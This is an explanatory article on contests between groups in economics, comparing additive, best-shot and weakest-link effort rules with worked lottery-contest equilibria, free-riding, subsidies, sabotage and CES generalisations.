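# Weakest-link, best-shot and additive effort in contests between groups

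## Contests between groups and three ways to combine effort

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side puts in effort it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. Election campaigns, patent races, lobbying and war are all contests. In most of these, the sides are groups. Groups face a difficulty that lone contestants do not, because each member bears the burden of their own effort while the group's strength depends on how everyone's efforts combine.

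If five people defend something together and one of them does little, how safe they are depends on the kind of defence. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about computer systems, uses city walls to describe three cases. If the wall's strength comes from the builders' total labour, one idler among five otherwise equal workers reduces that strength by at most a fifth. If the wall varies in height and the city is only as safe as its lowest point, the idler's stretch determines the city's safety and the other four have largely wasted their time. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the idler makes no difference, provided somebody else builds a good wall. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

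Economists have studied how individual efforts combine in many kinds of joint protection. Sandler (2006) examined counter-terrorism, weapons proliferation control and burden sharing in military alliances, and found that the way efforts combine can change which policy makes sense.

People now ask the same question about advanced AI. Several companies and states are developing the technology at the same time, probably with unequal care, and a dangerous system from any one of them could harm people everywhere. If protection works like the wall with a low stretch, the least careful developer determines how well everyone is protected, whereas one good defence may be enough if it works like the highest of several walls.

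### The three rules

The groups in these contests compete for a shared prize, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, including members who did nothing to win it. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, call this a group-specific public good. A member's valuation is what winning is worth to that member, in the same units as the cost of effort. Valuations can differ within a group. When two towns lobby a county for its road budget, a haulage firm may gain a great deal from the new road and a retired couple in the same town almost nothing, though both can drive on it.

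A shared prize with private costs invites free-riding: spending little or nothing because other members' efforts will serve. How far the temptation goes depends on the aggregation rule, the function that turns the members' efforts into one group effort. (Economists who study contests usually call it an impact function.) Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of a group's n members and X for the effective group effort, the figure that counts in the contest. Then the three standard rules are:

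- additive rule: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best-shot rule: X = max{x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}
- weakest-link rule: X = min{x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}

The additive rule is also called perfect substitutes, because a unit of effort from one member can replace a unit from any other. The lobbying towns are an example from Sheremeta (2011), *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*. For the best-shot rule, Sheremeta describes teams whose members each submit a design for a new product, and the team with the best single design wins the reward. For the weakest-link rule, the example is a team whose members each have a separate task, and the team loses if any of them fails. Chowdhury and colleagues give an example from sport, fourball golf, in which only the better of two partners' scores counts.

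If the three members of a group spend 1, 4 and 7, the group's effective effort is 12 under the additive rule, 7 under the best-shot rule and 1 under the weakest-link rule.

The group's chance of winning with each of those figures depends on how effort translates into victory. The usual assumption is a lottery contest, in which a side's chance of winning is its effective effort divided by the total effective effort of all sides. As in a raffle, a side that puts in more is more likely to win but can still lose. If no one exerts any effort, each side has an equal chance. Sheremeta credits this form to a 1980 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock, who had individuals in mind, and Chowdhury and colleagues trace the group version to a 1990 paper by Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg. The group of three would have the following chances against a rival whose effective effort is 4.

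| Rule | Effective group effort | Chance of winning | Whose extra unit helps | Chance after one such unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 75% | Anyone's | 76% |
| Best-shot | 7 | 64% | The member spending 7 | 67% |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 20% | The member spending 1 | 33% |

The members spend 12 units in total in every row. Under the best-shot rule, the two lower spenders contribute nothing to the result, so they could free-ride by spending nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, the members spending 4 and 7 could both drop to 1, saving 9 units between them without changing the odds. The lowest spender cannot free-ride, because any further cut lowers the whole group's effort.

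### Hirshleifer's island and Cornes's dykes

The distinction comes from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper was about the voluntary provision of public goods, such as flood protection, that benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. It did not deal with rival groups. Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount available to everyone could be the smallest or the largest individual contribution, as well as the sum of contributions that economists had assumed.

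The main example, which Brooks retells in detail in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander may build a dyke along their own piece of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so the lowest dyke sets everyone's protection. Suppose one of two islanders is nervous, or a poor sailor, and wants a high dyke, while the other is content with a low one. The nervous islander will build only to the neighbour's height, because building any higher would waste money. Neither can free-ride by building nothing and relying on the other's dyke, because the sea would come in over the undefended coast and flood them both.

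Brooks reproduces a textbook game that illustrates the weakest-link rule. Two people can each pay 1 towards a joint project. If both pay, each receives a benefit of 2, for a net gain of 1. If only one pays, that person loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Both paying is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Neither paying is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose the money. In a third equilibrium, each pays with a probability of one half. The weakest-link rule therefore removes the reward for shirking, but people can still get stuck at a poor outcome because each expects the other to do nothing.

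*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original paper, placed the equilibrium at the top of the range, where both islanders build as high as the less eager of the two would want. But *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) proves that every common height from zero up to that point is also an equilibrium. Hirshleifer's answer therefore needs a further reason why people would settle on the highest one. Varian supplies one for cases where people act in turn. The first builder knows that the second will match any height up to the second's own preferred level, so the first has no reason to start low, and only the best equilibrium remains. This argument does not apply when everybody must choose at once.

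With this reservation, Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in a public good is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the additive rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. He thought this could explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, because when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, nobody can count on someone else to do it for them.

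Brooks objects to the island example. If two people divide a square island down the middle, each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square. An owner who worries about the neighbour's dyke can add a third length along the boundary between the plots, at half as much cost again, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The lowest dyke then no longer sets the protection for both. This is a good objection, and it matters beyond the example because a weakest-link rule describes a group only if its members have no affordable way to protect themselves separately. Anyone who applies the rule to a real case has to check this.

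Hirshleifer applies the best-shot rule to situations with a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, which any one person's effort might secure. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) illustrates the rule with research, where the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, uses the example of defending the Earth against asteroids, because one successful interception saves everybody and a second would add nothing. It is efficient for whoever can do the job most cheaply to do it alone, but everyone would rather someone else did it.

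Richard Cornes's 1993 paper *Dyke maintenance and other stories* developed the idea further. According to Varian, it examined how a change in the distribution of income alters what people contribute. It also helped to introduce milder versions of the two extreme rules. In what Arce and Sandler call a weaker-link case, the smallest contribution has the largest effect on everyone's welfare, the second smallest has the next largest effect, and so on. On a hilly island, for instance, a higher dyke on one stretch may do a little good even if the neighbouring stretch is low. Hirshleifer's correction gives a simple way to write such cases, as a weighted sum of the contributions ranked from smallest to largest. The rule is additive if every weight is 1, and weakest-link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ on efforts of 1, 4 and 7 would give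 a group effort of 4.75, between the weakest-link result of 1 and the additive result of 12. Arce and Sandler doubt that the strict rules are common among international problems and think the milder ones are more relevant.

### What changes when a rival responds

A rival group has reason to adjust its spending to what it expects the other side to spend, whereas the sea does not respond to the height of a dyke. This difference changes the problem in several ways.

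When a defender faces an attacker, the protection it gets from a given effort is no longer fixed. Varian considers a simple case with one defender and one attacker, where the chance that a system fails depends on the gap between their efforts. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what is at stake for each, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker still keeps attacking. A small shift in costs can therefore move a defender from modest to maximum effort, even if what it is protecting stays the same.

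Efforts on opposite sides of a contest also partly cancel. In a lottery contest, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two groups' efforts, so if both groups double their effort, the odds stay the same and everyone is worse off. A higher dyke benefits the whole island, but a group that fights harder gains mostly at the other group's expense, so more effort is not clearly good for the two groups taken together.

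Hirshleifer's results also may not carry over to contests between groups. In *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010) studied a family of rules that runs from near the sum of members' efforts to near the minimum. When competing groups are equal in size and all members of a group value the prize equally, each member exerts the same effort under every rule in the family. Making members more dependent on one another therefore does not by itself reduce free-riding when the rival group operates under the same rule. It matters when groups differ in size or when members of the same group value the prize differently.

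### The two-player lottery contest

The basic calculation has only one player on each side. Player 1 values the prize at v₁ and spends x₁; player 2 values it at v₂ and spends x₂. Player 1's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the valuation, minus the effort:

v₁ · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

It pays to spend more for as long as the next unit of effort adds more than one unit to the expected prize. Player 1 should stop where the two are equal, and differentiating the first term gives that point:

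v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1

Player 2's condition is the mirror image, v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Both left-hand sides equal 1, so v₁x₂ = v₂x₁, which means that the players spend in proportion to their valuations. Putting x₂ = x₁v₂/v₁ back into the first condition and solving for x₁ yields

x₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and, in the same way, x₂ = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)²

Player 1 then wins with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Kolmar and Rommeswinkel follow the same steps for groups of equal size, and their formula gives the two-player result when each group has one member.

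If both players value the prize at 60, each exerts 60³/120² = 15 units of effort, wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 30 − 15 = 15. Neither can gain by changing their effort alone. Raising it to 20 increases the chance of winning to 57% but cuts the payoff to about 14.3, and lowering it to 10 cuts the payoff to 14. If both exerted only 7.5, each would still win half the time and would expect a payoff of 22.5. They would need some way to enforce such an agreement, because a player whose rival exerts 7.5 can raise their own payoff to about 25 by exerting 13.7.

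Solving the first condition for x₁ gives player 1's best reply to the rival's spending, x₁ = √(v₁x₂) − x₂. As the rival spends more, the best reply first rises and then falls. For a player with a valuation of 60, it is about 12.3 when the rival spends 5, 15 when the rival spends 15, and about 12.4 when the rival spends 30. If the rival spends 60 or more, the player does best to spend nothing.

Unequal valuations favor the player who values the prize more. In Sheremeta's example, one player values the prize at 90 and the other at 60. The first spends 21.6 and wins 60% of the time, while the second spends 14.4. Their expected payoffs are 32.4 and 9.6, a proportionally much wider gap than the one between their valuations. Contests between groups often reduce to the same calculation, with one member of each group in place of the single player, and the aggregation rule strongly influences which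 member that is.

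## What theory predicts when both groups follow the same rule

The two-player calculation needs one change before it applies to groups: a member's effort now counts only through the aggregation rule. Let X be the effective effort of a member's own group and Y that of the rival group. A member who values the prize at v and spends x has an expected payoff of

v · X/(X + Y) − x

All members choose their effort at the same time and know everyone's valuation. Costs are linear, with each unit of effort costing 1.

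The valuations Sheremeta chose for a laboratory experiment show clearly how the rules differ. Each group has one strong member, who values the prize highly, and two weak ones. In the equal contest, both groups have valuations of 60, 30 and 30. In the unequal contest, a group with valuations of 90, 15 and 15 faces a group with 60, 30 and 30. The valuations in every group add up to 120. Sheremeta likens the 90/15/15 group to a team with a highly motivated manager and poorly motivated workers, and its rival to a team with a less motivated manager and better motivated workers.

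A "strong" member can also be a more able one. With linear costs, a member who values the prize twice as much as a colleague behaves the same as one who values it equally but has half the cost per unit of effort.

### Additive rule: only the keenest member spends

The literature on group contests starts with the additive rule. *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990) modelled groups of different sizes competing for a shared prize. *Contests with group-specific public-good prizes* (Baik, 2008) allowed members of the same group to value the prize differently, as did a 1993 paper by Baik.

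Under this rule, an extra unit of effort raises X by one whoever supplies it, and so raises the group's chance of winning by the same amount, Y/(X + Y)² per unit. What the extra unit is worth to a member is that figure times the member's valuation:

marginal gain = v · Y/(X + Y)²

The marginal cost is 1 for everyone so, as in the two-player contest, a member who spends anything in equilibrium must have a marginal gain of exactly 1. Two members with different valuations cannot both meet that condition, because the rest of the formula for marginal gain is the same for both.

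Under the additive rule, only the member who values the prize more spends anything. Suppose one member values the prize at 30 and another at 60, and each unit of effort costs 1. If the first member were spending and had a marginal gain of 1, the second would have a marginal gain of 2 and would want to add effort. By the time the second member's marginal gain had fallen to 1, the first member's would be ½, which is less than the cost of a unit, so the first member would stop spending altogether. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) proves the result in much this way.

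The contest between groups therefore reduces to a contest between their strongest members, and the other members spend nothing. When the groups are equal, this is the earlier example of 60 against 60, in which each player spends 15 and expects a payoff of 15. The weak members value the prize half as much, at 30, but they also expect 15 because they have an even chance of winning and no spending to subtract.

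The unequal contest becomes the example of 90 against 60, with efforts of 21.6 and 14.4, so the 90/15/15 group wins 60% of the time. In the other group, the weak members expect payoffs of 12 each, more than the 9.6 expected by the strong member, who makes all the effort.

A weak member who contributed out of guilt would not help the group either. Given the rival's effort, the strong member in the equal contest wants the group's total effort to be 15. If a weak member puts in 2, the strong member's best reply is to put in 13, which keeps the total at 15.

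If several members share the highest valuation, the condition determines their total spending but not how they divide it. Three members who each valued the prize at 60 would spend 15 in total, as much as one of them would spend alone, and might contribute 5 each. This is why, as Sheremeta summarises the result of Katz and colleagues, a group's effort depends on how much its members value the prize and not on how many members it has.

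Baik describes the outcome as underinvestment by the group as a whole. In the example, the group spends 15, but a single decision-maker who cared about all three members would value the prize at 120 and spend about 27 against a rival who spends 15. If both groups overcame their free-riding, each would spend 30, the odds would still be even, and each group's combined expected payoff would fall from 45 to 30. Free-riding therefore saves both groups money when they suffer from it equally, although it hurts a group whose rival does not suffer from it.

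Baik's main model adds limited budgets, which reduce the free-riding. Suppose the strong member of each group in the equal contest could spend only 5. The weak members would then gain from contributing, and would together raise their group's total to 7.5, the point at which someone with a valuation of 30 stops gaining from further effort. With a limit of 10, the weak members would contribute nothing, because the group's total would already be above 7.5.

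### Rising costs bring the other members back

The prediction that one person does everything depends on each unit of effort costing the same, however much that person supplies. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, instead assume convex costs, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last. They also assume that the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. Since that small amount is worth something to anyone who values the prize, every member then contributes.

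In the example, suppose instead that x units of effort cost x²/15. Fifteen units still cost 15, but the marginal cost is now 2x/15, which rises from near zero at the start to 2 at the fifteenth unit. In the equal contest, each group's total effort is again 15. At that total, a further unit is worth 1 to the strong member and ½ to each weak member. Each member adds effort until the marginal cost equals that value, so the strong member contributes 7.5 units and each weak member 3.75. The group's total is the same as under linear costs, but all three members now contribute.

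These costs change the prediction for the unequal contest more. Members now spend in proportion to their valuations: 11.25, 1.875 and 1.875 in the 90/15/15 group, and 7.5, 3.75 and 3.75 in the other. Both groups spend 15 in total, so each wins half the time. The 90/15/15 group loses its advantage because a group's strength now depends on the sum of its members' valuations, which is 120 for both. Its predicted 60% win rate therefore depends heavily on the assumed costs.

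Under the additive rule, free-riding can be extreme even when effort costs are only nearly linear, whereas moderate convexity spreads effort more evenly between members. Lee and Song (2014), in *Optimal Group Contest*, give formulas for two-member groups in which x units of effort cost an amount proportional to xᵏ. The ratio of the strong member's effort to the weak member's is the ratio of their valuations raised to the power 1/(k − 1). If the strong member's valuation is double the weak member's, the strong member exerts 1.4 times as much effort when k is 3, twice as much when k is 2, four times as much when k is 1.5 and 1,024 times as much when k is 1.1.

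Esteban and Ray argue that each further unit of effort normally costs more than the last. Someone who gives time has only 24 hours in the day, and each further hour displaces a more valuable activity. Someone who gives money faces a constant cost only if they can borrow as much as they like at a fixed rate. Esteban and Ray expect the cost to rise most steeply for poor groups, which find it harder to borrow and more often contribute time. On this view, the one-spender prediction should fit an industry association that hires lobbyists better than it fits a tenants' campaign.

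### Best-shot rule: one member spends, and it may be the wrong one

Under the best-shot rule, any effort below the group's highest is wasted, so in any equilibrium at most one member of each group is active. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for both linear and convex costs. With convex costs, a weak member's first units of effort have a low cost, but they are still wasted if another member of the group exerts more effort.

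The best-shot rule does not determine which member of a group is active. There is always an equilibrium in which only the member with the most to gain in each group exerts effort, and efforts and chances of winning are then the same as under the additive rule with linear costs. But there may be other equilibria in which that member exerts no effort and one with less to gain does instead.

Suppose that one weak member in each group of the equal contest exerts an effort of 7.5, the equilibrium effort for two players who both value the prize at 30. Each group then wins half the time, so a strong member who does nothing expects a payoff of 30. As in the two-player contest, the strong member's best reply to a rival effort of 7.5 is about 13.7, but this yields only about 25, so the strong member does better by staying idle.

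This situation could not last under the additive rule, because the strong member could add 6.2 to the colleague's 7.5, reaching 13.7, and raise their own payoff from 30 to 32.6. Under the best-shot rule, members cannot build on each other's effort. Anyone who wants to exceed the current best has to supply the whole effort alone, which helps sustain free-riding by strong members.

Chowdhury and colleagues work out how far it can go. Let v be the strong member's valuation, w the valuation of the colleague who is active, and p the group's chance of winning with that colleague active. Idleness is worth pv to the strong member. Stepping in with the best possible effort against a rival effort of Y is worth (√v − √Y)². The active colleague is already making their own best reply to Y, which means that Y = w(1 − p)². Substituting this and rearranging, the strong member is content to free-ride as long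 as

v/w ≤ (1 + √p)²

In the equal contest with weak members active on both sides, p is ½ and the limit is about 2.9. The actual ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the condition holds. If only one group relies on a weak member, the limit is about 2.5 and the condition still holds. Any of the three members in each group can therefore be the active one, which gives nine equilibria. Together, the groups spend 30 if both strong members are active, 20 if one is, and 15 if neither is.

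Because p is always below 1, the limit is always below 4, so a member who values the prize at least four times as much as any teammate cannot leave the effort to them. In the 90/15/15 group the ratio is 6, so the strong member must compete. In the 60/30/30 group, either the strong member or a weak one may compete. If a weak member competes against the rival with a valuation of 90, their efforts are 5.6 and 16.9, and the weak member's group wins only a quarter of the time. The limit is then 2.25, still above the group's ratio of 2, so the strong member leaves the effort to the weak one. This gives the strong member an expected payoff of 15, compared with 9.6 in the equilibrium where the strong member competes. The 90/15/15 group's chance of winning is 60% against the strong member and 75% against a weak one.

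Chowdhury and colleagues connect this to a puzzle about alliances. If the most capable member always does all the work, it is hard to see why that member would join, since it could spend the same amount alone and win just as often. The equilibria in which a weaker partner does the work give it a reason to join. They also offer a simpler reason in a footnote, which is that being in the same alliance stops the other members from becoming opponents.

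Theory offers little basis for predicting which equilibrium a real group would reach. Sheremeta expected the strong members to be active, because everybody in the equal contest then has the same expected payoff of 15. The alternatives are lopsided: when both groups rely on a weak member, the expected payoff is 30 for the strong member, 7.5 for the active weak member and 15 for the idle one. Sheremeta also describes the equal-payoff outcome as best for the whole group, but that cannot be right for the strong members, who would earn twice as much in the lopsided equilibrium. Under the best-shot rule the members disagree about who should act, and appealing to their common interest does not resolve the disagreement. Fairness might resolve it, or the fact that the strong member stands out.

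### Weakest-link rule: everybody matches, at almost any level

Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, applied the weakest-link rule. Any effort above the group's lowest is wasted, so in equilibrium all members of a group exert the same effort.

Once they do, a member acting alone can change the result only by spending less, and will do so only if the last unit is worth less to them than it costs. So a common level of effort is an equilibrium as long as every member finds the last unit worth paying for:

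v · Y/(X + Y)² ≥ 1 for each member

The member with the lowest valuation is the first to fail this test. If that member passes, everyone does, so the other members' valuations do not matter.

In the equal contest, the lowest valuation is 30 on both sides. If both groups spend the same amount, the condition becomes X ≤ 7.5, and every common level from 0 to 7.5 is an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley found the same kind of range in Hirshleifer's island example, where the threat is the sea rather than a rival group.

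The groups need not settle at the same level, either. Suppose everyone in one group spends 5 and everyone in the other spends 2. The last unit spent is worth about 1.2 to the weak members of the first group and about 3.1 to those of the second, so none of them wants to cut back, and none can raise their group's effort alone. The first group wins 71% of the time, even though the two groups differ only in what their members expect of one another.

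At the bottom of the range, nobody spends anything. Each group wins half the time, and all six members are better off than in any equilibrium where both groups spend the same positive amount. But this outcome would break down if the members of a group could talk to each other, because the three of them could agree to spend a tiny amount each and win for certain.

To narrow the range, economists ask which equilibria would survive such agreements within a group. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) rule out an equilibrium if some members of one group could change their efforts together, while everyone else's efforts stay the same, so that none of those members loses and at least one gains. Economists call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no such subgroup can upset it, and here it is the best common equilibrium. Lee proves that a weakest-link contest has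 exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium.

In the weakest-link contest, everyone in a group spends what the member who values the prize least would choose. The others would match any effort up to that level, but that member would refuse to go beyond it. Members therefore spend what two players would if each had the lowest valuation in their group. In the equal contest, both of these valuations are 30, and every member spends 7.5. In the unequal contest, they are 15 for the 90/15/15 group and 30 for the 60/30/30 group. Each member of the 90/15/15 group spends 3.3, each member of the 60/30/30 group spends 6.7, and the 90/15/15 group wins 33% of the time.

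Lee concludes that there is no free-riding problem, which is true in the strict sense. But effort can still be very low, for two reasons. Members may expect little effort from one another and match it, even if all of them would prefer a higher level. And even in the best common equilibrium, the least interested member limits the group's effective effort. In the equal contest, one more unit of effective group effort would be worth 2 to the strong member, who would willingly give up 1 for it but cannot raise effective effort alone. The group exerts 22.5 units of effort to obtain an effective 7.5, whereas under the additive rule it exerts 15 and gets 15.

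One remedy is for the strong member to subsidise the weak members' effort. Lee raised the question in a doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on Economic Agents' Incentives and Decision Making* (2009), and the 2012 paper finds that, in a contest between two groups of two, high-valuation members have reason to subsidise low-valuation ones. For example, suppose that in the unequal contest the member with a valuation of 90 offers to pay half of both weak colleagues' costs. The weak members now behave as if the prize were worth 30 to them. Everyone on both sides puts in 7.5 of effort, and each group has an even chance of winning. The strong member pays 15, half of it for the colleagues, but their expected payoff rises from 26.7 to 30. Each weak member's expected payoff also rises, from 1.7 to 3.75.

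Supporting colleagues does not always raise a member's own expected payoff. If a member with a valuation of 60 made the same offer in the equal contest, their expected payoff would fall from 22.5 to 13.3, because supporting the two colleagues costs a lot and the gap in valuations is too small to justify the expense.

### The rule determines which group is strong

The predictions for the unequal contest, side by side, are as follows.

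| Rule | Efforts in the 90/15/15 group | Efforts in the 60/30/30 group | Chance that the 90/15/15 group wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, linear costs | 21.6, 0, 0 | 14.4, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Additive, cost of x²/15 | 11.25, 1.9, 1.9 | 7.5, 3.75, 3.75 | 50% |
| Best-shot, strong members active | 21.6, 0, 0 | 14.4, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Best-shot, one weak member active in the 60/30/30 group | 16.9, 0, 0 | 0, 5.6, 0 | 75% |
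| Weakest-link, best common equilibrium | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 33% |

Which group is stronger depends on how members' efforts combine, so a group with the same members and the same motives can be the favourite under one rule and the underdog under another. Under the best-shot rule, where only the best effort counts, a group is as strong as its keenest member, provided that member is the one who acts. A group is also as strong as its keenest member when efforts add up and costs are linear. Under the weakest-link rule, it is as strong as its least keen member.

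This matters to anyone who can shift motivation within a group. Suppose someone evened out the valuations of the 90/15/15 group to 40/40/40, leaving the total unchanged. Against the 60/30/30 group, it would now win 57% of weakest-link contests, up from 33%. Under the additive rule, it would win 40% with linear costs, down from 60%, while with costs of x²/15 the change would make no difference.

Sheremeta applies the point to a chief executive dividing bonus money among one manager and several workers. In a best-shot contest, the manager should get the largest bonus. Most real competitions need either coordination or high joint effort, and for these Sheremeta thinks a more equal split would probably work better. The theory supports this advice for weakest-link contests. For additive contests with linear costs, it supports the opposite, and Sheremeta's recommendation rests instead on the subjects'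 behavior, which departed from the prediction.

These predictions all assume that both groups follow the same rule. That assumption fits two teams in the same sport or two towns lobbying the same county, but it often doesn't fit an attacker and a defender.

### Members who want their own group to lose

The models so far also assume that every member wants the group to win, but some members may not want the prize. Baik and Lee give the example of regions that compete to host an airport. Some residents of the chosen region gain jobs and business, while others get noise, pollution and traffic. Baik and Lee study members who sabotage their own group, whereas earlier work on sabotage in contests mostly looked at people who undermine their rivals.

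In the model, each member can exert effort, at a linear cost, to help their own group win, to hinder it, or both. Under the additive rule, a group's effective effort is the sum of its members' helpful efforts minus θ times the sum of their sabotage, where θ measures how effective sabotage is. Effective effort can be negative, so Baik and Lee extend the lottery to cover this case. If both groups' effective efforts are negative, each group's chance of losing is its share of their combined shortfall below zero.

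Baik and Lee find two kinds of outcome in equilibrium, and nobody works for both sides in either. In both, only one member of each group exerts effort and the rest free-ride. In the first kind there is no sabotage, and the member with the most to gain exerts exactly the effort that the ordinary additive rule predicts. In the second, all effort is sabotage. The member with the most to lose works to keep their own group from winning, so the two groups in effect compete to lose.

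If the keenest supporters in the two regions value the airport at v₁ and v₂, opponents do not sabotage it as long as θ times the harm to the worst-affected resident is at most v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). If both supporters value the airport at 60, this threshold is 30.

Sabotage is all or nothing because each further unit lowers the group's chance by more than the one before. An opponent who begins at all should therefore continue until the sabotage completely cancels the group's effort. With θ equal to 1, that means spending 15 to offset the supporter's 15, which cuts the chance of getting the airport from a half to zero. This is worthwhile for an opponent who would suffer harm of 40, since it saves an expected 20, but not for one who would suffer harm of 20, since it saves only 10.

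The opponent does not necessarily prevail then, because the second kind of outcome requires the opponents' stakes to be much higher than the supporters'. If the worst-affected resident of each region would suffer harm of 60 and θ is 1, sabotage prevails only if no supporter in any region values the airport at more than 30. No set of fixed choices is stable in the range between the two conditions, which includes the case of supporters at 60 facing opponents at 40. The opponent would cancel the supporter's effort, the supporter would then have no reason to make it, and without that effort the opponent would have nothing to cancel.

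Baik and Lee treat only the additive rule, but the logic of the other two suggests that an unwilling member would matter differently under each. Under the best-shot rule, a member who merely refuses to help does no damage as long as a colleague is willing to act. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who wants the group to lose can reduce its effective effort to zero by contributing no effort, whatever the others do.

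## Rules between the extremes, all-pay contests and group size

Many groups fall somewhere between the three standard rules. In a research team or an army with specialised units, a strong member can make up for part of a colleague's weakness, but not all of it. Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution rule, or CES rule. It has one parameter, γ, which sets how easily one member's effort can replace another's. For a group of n members,

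X = n · [(x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₙ^γ)/n]^(1/γ)

The formula for X raises each effort to the power γ, averages the results, raises that average to the power 1/γ, and multiplies by the number of members, n. With γ = 1 this is the additive rule. As γ falls, low efforts weigh more heavily in the average, and as γ goes to minus infinity, X approaches n times the lowest effort, which is the weakest-link rule multiplied by n. In a lottery between groups of equal size, this factor does not affect the odds.

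This version comes from Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (2011). Their 2010 paper used the formula without either n. For efforts of 1, 4 and 7, that formula gives a group effort of 31.9 at γ = ½, far more than the sum, and 0.7 at γ = −1, less than the lowest single effort. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, point out that when γ is negative in the same formula, two people working equally hard achieve less than one of them would alone.

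The table applies the corrected formula to efforts of 1, 4 and 7, and then to the contests from the previous section.

| γ | Group effort from 1, 4 and 7 | Equilibrium efforts when both groups have valuations of 60, 30 and 30 | Chance that 90/15/15 beats 60/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 12 | 15, 0, 0 | 60% |
| ½ | 10.6 | 7.5, 1.9, 1.9 | 50% |
| −1 | 6.5 | 3.9, 2.8, 2.8 | 39% |
| Falling without limit | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 37% |

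Free-riding decreases as γ falls and members' efforts become harder to substitute for one another. With linear costs, the ratio of two members' efforts equals the ratio of their valuations raised to the power 1/(1 − γ). A member who values the prize twice as much as another therefore exerts 1,024 times as much effort at γ = 0.9, four times as much at γ = ½ and 1.4 times as much at γ = −1. Convex costs had a similar effect in the previous section.

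But a more even split of the work does not make the group stronger. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013), in *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, found that a group whose members value the prize differently becomes less likely to win as its members' efforts become more complementary. Suppose two groups each have three members, who value the prize at 60, 30 and 30, and both groups start with the additive rule. If one group moves to γ = ½, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. Its weak members now contribute, but its strong member cuts back by more than enough to offset this.

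The last row of the table differs from the weakest-link contest of the previous section. Each member of the 60/30/30 groups spends only 3, compared with 7.5 in the best common equilibrium of that contest. Under the strict minimum, if one member slips below the others, everyone's effort counts only up to that member's level. Under any CES rule, however close to the minimum, when one of several equal contributors makes a very small cut, the group loses only what that member withholds, as under the additive rule. Members therefore have less reason to keep up. The low level is also an equilibrium under the strict minimum, but not the one members would choose together. This helps to explain why Kolmar and Rommeswinkel found no reduction in free-riding among identical members where Hirshleifer had expected one.

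### Weaker-link and better-shot rules

When γ is below 1, the CES rule is a weaker-link rule of the kind Arce and Sandler described. If γ = −1 and three members spend 1, 4 and 7, one more unit from the member spending 1 raises group effort by about 3.6, while one more from the member spending 7 raises it by about 0.1.

Better-shot rules are milder versions of the best-shot rule. The highest effort counts most, but the others still help. Lee and Song get these rules by setting γ above 1 in the plain formula, without the two n's. For efforts of 1, 4 and 7, the result is 8.1 at γ = 2 and approaches 7 as γ rises. At γ = 2, an extra unit of effort adds about 0.88 if it comes from the highest contributor and about 0.18 if it comes from the lowest.

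Better-shot rules are harder to analyse. When γ is greater than the exponent in the cost function, the usual calculation gives a solution in which the less motivated member works harder than the more motivated one. Lee and Song show that this is not an equilibrium, because a member can gain from a large change in effort, such as giving up altogether, even when no small change would help. They leave that range unsolved.

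### Best-shot all-pay contests

The lottery gives the weaker side some chance of winning. In an all-pay contest, the side with the highest effective effort is certain to win, and ties are broken at random.

When two individuals both value the prize at 60, no pair of fixed efforts is stable. If one spends 20, the other can win by spending slightly more, and the first then has reason to go higher still. Once the bidding nears 60, the player who is behind does better to spend nothing, and then the leader could win with almost nothing. In equilibrium, each player picks an effort at random, with every amount from 0 to 60 equally likely. Spending x then wins with probability x/60, so the expected winnings are x, equal to the amount spent, and each player's expected payoff is zero. In the lottery contest, each player's expected payoff was 15.

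Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, replace the individuals with groups. They have in mind contests of ideas, such as the briefs outsiders file to support one side in American court cases. A brief that repeats an argument already made adds little, so the best one matters most. In the lottery version of the best-shot contest, at most one member of each group is active, yet outsiders filed more than 150 briefs in the Supreme Court's 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act.

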